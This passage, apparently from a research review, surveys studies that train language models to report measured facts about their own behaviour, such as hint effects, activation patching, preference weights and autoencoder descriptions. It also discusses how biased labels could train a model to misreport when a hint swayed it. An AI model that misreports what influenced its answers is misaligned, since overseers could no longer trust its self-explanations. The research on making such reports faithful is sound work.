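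To find human confabulation in a model, researchers would need a task that experiments have shown people describe incorrectly, such as catching a ball. They could train one model on what catchers say about their gaze and another on corrected accounts. If only the first model repeated the catchers' mistake when explaining its own catches, it would have learned the error from people, and correcting the training data would help. That correction would not stop a model from falsely saying it carried the 1 when adding, because the people who wrote about carrying the 1 described their own method accurately.

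## Training models on measurements of their own behaviour

A developer can experiment on a model, record the results, and train the model to report them. Nobody has to introspect to produce these training targets. They also describe the model itself, whereas correcting people's accounts of their own thinking can't make those accounts true of a model that works differently.

### From a test to a training sentence

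Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, did this with hints in multiple-choice questions. With an invented question, their procedure works like this:

1. The researchers ask a model which gas plants absorb for photosynthesis: (A) oxygen, (B) nitrogen, (C) carbon dioxide or (D) hydrogen. The prompt ends with "Hint: The answer is B", and the model answers B.
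2. They delete the hint and ask again. The model answers C.
3. They show the model the question with the hint and ask how its answer would change if the hint were removed.
4. They train it to reply that the most likely output would change to "Answer: C".

If the model had answered B both times, the target would have been that its output would remain unchanged.

A person explaining the right answer might write that plants turn carbon dioxide into sugar. That justifies C well but gives no information about whether a hint influenced anyone. The sentence based on measured behaviour is a process report and doesn't justify any answer. The report is limited because it states that the hint made the difference but not how.

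Let T(m, x) be the sentence that the test produces for a model m and an input x. Training minimises

L(q) = −E[log q(T(m, x) | x)],

which is lowest when q gives the measured sentence a probability of 1. In imitation training, the best q was the distribution of human reports, whatever the model did. Here the target depends on the model, and one that ignored the hint would get a different sentence for the same question.

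The loss rewards the right sentence however the model arrives at it. A model might learn that hints usually matter on hard questions, for example, and an outsider could learn that too. Li and colleagues therefore used a form of the observer test. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict the effects of hints on themselves and on each other. The table shows how often the whole sentence was right:

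| Model giving the explanation | Explaining Qwen | Explaining Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 83.4% | 56.7% |
| Llama | 58.1% | 63.8% |

Each model explained its own behaviour better than the other model did. Before training, both models were right less than 10% of the time. Untrained Qwen predicted that removing the hint would change its answer on only 8.6% of questions, but removing it changed the answer on two-thirds of them.

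A fairly simple possible explanation for Qwen's advantage is that it can predict what it would answer without the hint by ignoring the hint and answering the question again. Llama can do the same, but this gives Llama's own answer, so Llama also has to learn where Qwen's knowledge differs from its own.

*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether the benefit comes from the explanations or just from extra practice at the task. On a sentiment task using short texts, training on explanations built from the models' own predictions raised the faithfulness scores of 13-billion-parameter models by 0.09 to 0.29, depending on the style of explanation. Training on the correct task labels often raised the scores by less than 0.01 or lowered them.

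### Measurements inside the model

Li and colleagues also trained models to report two kinds of measurement of their internal activity. The first is activation patching, in which researchers run a model on "Paris is the capital of" but replace part of its internal activity with activity from "Rome is the capital of". The model has to predict whether its answer changes, and to what. Qwen predicted its own results exactly in 64% of cases, and Llama predicted Qwen's in 54%. But Qwen still got 60% right when the researchers trained it without showing it the inserted activity, so most of its success came from the prompt and the location of the replacement rather than from reading the activity.

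The second kind of target describes a feature, a pattern of internal activity that responds to a certain type of input. If a feature responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", its description might be "city names". Llama-3.1-8B's descriptions of its own features scored 76 out of 100 for similarity to existing labels. Qwen's descriptions of the same features scored 70, and those of the much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored between 64 and 74, depending on how the researchers fed it the smaller model's activity. But Llama-3-8B, a close relative of Llama-3.1-8B, scored 77. Having similar internal activity helped, even when a model was describing another model's features.

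Measured targets inherit the errors of the measuring method. Here, a language model wrote the feature labels from text that activated each feature. Li and colleagues examined 100 descriptions that had scored zero and traced 43.5% of the failures to vague or wrong labels, and only about 27% to clear mistakes by the trained model. One feature responded to phrases such as "rather than". Its label described computing terms, while the trained model correctly described comparisons and contrasts. A model can therefore sometimes be more accurate than its labels, but this would be less likely if the errors were systematic, for example if the labelling method always overlooked punctuation.

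Deleting part of a prompt can also mislead. Suppose a prompt contains the same hint twice, and one copy is enough to make the model answer B. Deleting either copy alone doesn't change the answer, so the measured target for each copy is that the output would stay the same without it. Both targets are true, but a reader would conclude from them that the hints had no influence, when together they decided the answer.

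### Random preferences for Macbeth

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, measured attribute weights instead of single answers. They invented 100 choosers, each with one kind of decision to make, such as Macbeth, who chose condos. The options differed on five attributes. To give models preferences that nobody could guess, the researchers assigned each attribute a random weight between −100 and +100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

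The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without stating the weights. They then had the models make 50 new choices for each character and fitted weights to those choices, much as psychologists did with people choosing homes. The fitted weights correlated .84 and .87 with the random ones, so the training had worked. In separate conversations, the researchers gave the models more pairs of options and asked them to report the weights they were using, but not their choice, so the models couldn't infer the weights from their earlier choices.

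The table shows how closely the reported weights correlated with the weights that guided the choices:

| Model giving the report | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, never trained on the choices | .10 | −.01 |
| Trained on the choices | .54 | .50 |
| Then trained on correct reports for other characters | .74 | .75 |

The original models serve as a control for common sense, because they would also have done well if people's usual preferences had been enough to guess the weights. After training on correct reports, the models' correlations were close to the .80 that people reached in one of the studies of homes, but the tasks differ too much to rank people and models.

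The control doesn't cover an observer who has studied the choices. Fifty choices per character reveal a lot about the weights, so another model trained on those choices could probably report the weights too. Plunkett and colleagues also say they did not test whether the models were introspecting. Training on the choices may have made the models report the weights correctly as a side effect. For example, a model may have stored "Macbeth likes low ceilings" as a fact about Macbeth, then used it both to choose and to report. Beauvois and Cambon's memorisers gave accurate reports for a similar reason.

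Developers mostly want to know about preferences they did not train into a model. The researchers therefore tested the models on 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean choosing a breakfast cereal. The models had to rely on their existing ideas about these characters. Training on correct reports about the original characters raised the correlations for the new ones from .46 to .71 in GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 in GPT-4o-mini.

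This is a large improvement, but some of it could come from learning how to use the scale. One prompt asked which vacuum system Jason Bourne would prefer. Suppose the model's true weights are 80 for suction, −60 for noise, 40 for capacity, 20 for hose reach and 60 for filtration. If it interprets the question as asking how important each attribute is, it may report 80, 60, 40, 20 and 60. Only one sign is wrong, but the correlation between the reported and true weights is just .23. Training on correct reports, about half of them negative, would teach the model to use the minus sign. Plunkett and colleagues could check this by scoring the signs and sizes separately. They note that they haven't tested whether the training helps with anything other than weighing attributes.

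### Explanations that overtake their labels

Training a model to explain itself can change the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the original model fixed and training a copy to explain it. A model in use has to explain its current behaviour, but its training labels describe an earlier version of the model.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that a model can learn to explain its current behaviour from labels that are out of date. They trained Qwen3-8B separately on three tasks: answering exam questions with hints, judging people's conduct in stories from Reddit, and deciding whether to refuse requests from users with different stated roles. In each task, the model learned to predict how its response would change if the researchers removed part of the prompt, such as the hint. The labels came from the original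 model and never changed. The researchers trained the model to minimise

explanation loss + λ × KL(original answers ‖ current answers),

where the second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and penalises the model for drifting away from its original answers.

With λ set to 1, the model still drifted, but less. Suppose it used to answer A with a hint and B without it, so its label for that question was that removing the hint changes the answer to B. After training, it answers B with or without the hint. If it has only learned to copy its labels, it will still predict a change, but if it tracks its own behaviour, it will predict that the answer stays at B.

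When the old labels and the current behaviour conflicted on new examples, the model's explanation matched its current behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for the Reddit stories and 63% for refusals. Over all the hint questions, its explanations matched its current behaviour about 88% of the time and the original model's behaviour 78.5% of the time. To check whether the new behaviour was just easier to predict, the researchers trained a fresh copy of Qwen to explain it, and that copy's explanations matched the new behaviour only 78.5% of the time.

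Without the penalty for drifting, the result reversed, and the explanations fitted the original model better than the current one.

A likely reason for the effect is that the model reuses the computation behind its answers when it explains them. To test this, Guo and colleagues swapped internal activity between pairs of prompts, one position at a time, and measured how much each swap shifted the answer and the explanation. The two shifts correlated at .89 in the model trained with the penalty, .53 in the one trained without it, and .20 in the original model. These results fit the idea well, but the evidence is more mixed for answers the model gives without a hint, where the answer and explanation moved together only for swaps in one direction.

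The model's explanations also changed to match behaviour it learned from other training. The researchers taught it answers to nonsense questions about subjects such as "pseudoalloy microphases", without training it on any explanations of those answers. It then correctly predicted how removing a hint would change its answer for 90.5% of these questions and 79.8% of nonsense questions it had never seen. A copy without the nonsense training predicted these answers only at chance.

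In another experiment, Guo and colleagues tested how accurate the labels have to be. At every training step, they rewrote the labels so that a chosen share described the model's current behaviour and the rest gave a random alternative. When at least 70% of the labels were right, the explanations tracked the model's behaviour. At 60% or below, the explanations matched the behaviour of neither the current model nor the original.

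The 70% threshold may not hold generally, because it comes from one model on one task, at a learning rate five times the usual one. At the usual rate, bad labels did too little damage for the researchers to see a difference. Another experiment at the usual rate trained Qwen entirely on Llama's labels, which matched Qwen's own on only 53% of examples. Qwen still explained its own behaviour better than it explained that of the original Qwen or Llama, though its accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. This suggests labels measured on one model can sometimes be used to train another.

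Other results count against the idea that agreement between labels and behaviour is what matters. Higher learning rates made the model drift further from its labels but widened the gap in favour of its current behaviour. A training method that adjusts fewer parameters failed to produce the effect at its smaller settings, even though the model drifted less. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their account is incomplete. They also trained a separate model for each task, so we don't know whether a model that learns to explain the effect of hints would get better at explaining its refusals.

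### Human explanations as labels

If labels from a different model can work, labels from people might too, but nobody appears to have tested this. Guo and colleagues took all their labels from models or random noise.

Most human rationales would need to be translated into predictions about a model's behaviour before they could be compared with measurements of it. For example, "Plants turn carbon dioxide into sugar" doesn't address whether a hint changed the model's answer, so it can't be checked against a measurement of the hint's effect. Highlighted words are easier to translate. If an e-SNLI worker highlighted "surfing" as essential, researchers could treat this as a prediction that deleting the word will change the model's label. They could then count how often such predictions are right before using any of them for training.

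Larger models may make correct predictions more often. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text so that their own prediction would change. The percentage of edits that worked rose by 12 points with each doubling of model size. Larger models' explanations also overlapped more with human rationales. This suggests that the words people consider important are more often the ones that affect a large model's predictions, although overlap with successful edits doesn't imply agreement on every label.

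Human-written labels can be accurate on average and still train a model to misreport its own behaviour, because people's errors follow patterns. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions from its own knowledge and follows a hint on the other 20, but the people writing the labels always say the hint made no difference. The labels are right 80% of the time. The model can match every label by also saying that the hint made no difference, but this is wrong in all 20 cases where a developer would want to know about the hint.

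In the 70% experiment, the wrong labels were random, so no simple rule could reproduce them. Guo and colleagues' labels for refusals, however, were one-sided. Their data contained hardly any cases in which removing the user's role made the model refuse, and the model never learned to predict that change. The stocking survey would produce equally one-sided labels, because none of the shoppers mentioned position.

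Researchers could test two sets of human labels. For the first, they would give some people questions with hints and others the same questions without hints, then build each label from the two groups' most common answers. For the second, they would ask the people who saw a hint whether it had changed their answer. Errors about the model in the first set would come only from the process gap, meaning the differences between people and models. The second set would add errors from the reporting gap, because people can misreport what influenced them. If Qwen learned to explain itself from the first set but not the second, the problem would be people's reports rather than the differences between people and models.

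### Self-prediction without introspection

A model can predict its own behaviour without observing anything about how it works. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict details of the answers they would give to a prompt. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model trained on the same facts about Llama, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% when predicting itself, and Llama scored 36.6% when predicting GPT-4o.

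Binder and colleagues suggest that the models may simulate their own answers. A model asked for the second letter of the word it would write after "Near the summits of Mount" might internally produce "Fuji" and read off the "u". This would explain why the models did badly at predicting properties of long answers, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write, since they couldn't produce a whole review internally before replying.

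A model that simulates its own answer can learn that it would write "Fuji", but not why it would choose "Fuji" over "Everest". If it simulates its answer both with and without a hint, however, it has in effect run the researchers' experiment internally and can correctly report that the hint mattered. This only works if somebody asks about the hint, so a model that simulates well could answer hundreds of questions about possible influences and still not mention one that nobody thought of.

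The advantage over outsiders also appears in some experiments and not in others. When Binder and colleagues trained models to predict whether hints or questions such as "Are you sure?" would sway them, Llama scored 74.5% when predicting itself, and GPT-4o scored 76.5% when predicting Llama. Li and colleagues found an advantage with hints, but their models also had to name the answer they would give without one, which makes it more important to know what the model being predicted knows. Binder and colleagues' training did not consistently improve results on most other tests of self-knowledge.

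Models without special training may have no advantage in reporting on themselves. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 models on pairs of sentences such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". They measured how probable each model found each sentence, then asked it which was better English. If a model could consult its own probabilities, its replies should match them better than they match those of a nearly identical model. The replies showed no better match, even when the other model differed only in the random numbers used to start its training. The models usually recognised the better sentence by either method, so they had understood the question. They had not been trained on measurements of their own behaviour, so the result doesn't show that such training would fail.

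Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, reached a more favourable conclusion about models without such training. On tasks such as naming a later word in their own answer, models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). But the other models came from different developers or differed in size, so the advantage could arise solely because a model is more similar to itself than to any of them.

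A model may be able to predict measurements of its own internal activity without having access to that activity. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined an experiment in which models predicted labels based on their own internal activity while reading sentences about good and bad conduct, such as "I told my baby I hated her when she cried". Simple classifiers that saw only the words did as well as the models. When the researchers based the labels on an arbitrary pattern of activity unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than it would have by always guessing the more common label.

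Singh and colleagues argue that having access to information outsiders lack isn't enough for introspection. A model that classifies film reviews uses its internal states to do so, but nobody calls that introspection. They require a model to represent its own states as such, and they find no good evidence that current models do this. A developer who only wants true explanations can accept a lower standard. But if a model gets its explanations from a shortcut in the prompt, they may stop being true when the prompts change, so the developer will have to keep testing them.

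### Identifying a state and explaining a decision

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, introduced in 2026, also learn to describe a model's states without human labels. One copy of the model turns a sample of its internal activity into a few English phrases, and another copy tries to rebuild the activity from the phrases. Training rewards the first copy when the rebuilt activity is close to the original.

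Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this reward tests whether a description identifies a state, not whether it correctly explains what the state does. Suppose a description says that the state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The second copy may need only the first claim to rebuild the activity. If so, replacing the other claim with "the model is estimating the reader's social class" might hardly change the score.

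Šekrst and Geld's argument is conceptual, and they ran no experiment of their own. They point to results from Anthropic's researchers, who deleted individual claims about the input text from descriptions. Deleting true claims damaged the rebuilt activity most, but deleting false claims on a related subject damaged it more than deleting false claims on an unrelated one. The reward therefore partly favours false claims on related subjects. The rate of invented details did not fall during training, and nobody tested claims about what a state does.

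Feature descriptions like those of Li and colleagues have the same limitation. A description such as "city names" identifies which inputs activate a feature, but not what the feature contributes to an answer. Deleting a hint or replacing internal activity is a better basis for explaining a decision, because researchers record how the change affects the answer.

Researchers can also use natural language autoencoders this way. When a description indicated that Claude was planning to end a line with "rabbit", Anthropic's researchers changed the word to "mouse", rebuilt the activity from both versions, and added the difference between the two to the model's activity. The line then ended in "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld propose similar edits to claims about what a state does. If deleting "the model is deciding to soften bad news" leaves the rebuilt activity the same, the score did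 not support that claim. If the activity changes, researchers can add the difference to the model's activity and see whether it delivers bad news more bluntly.
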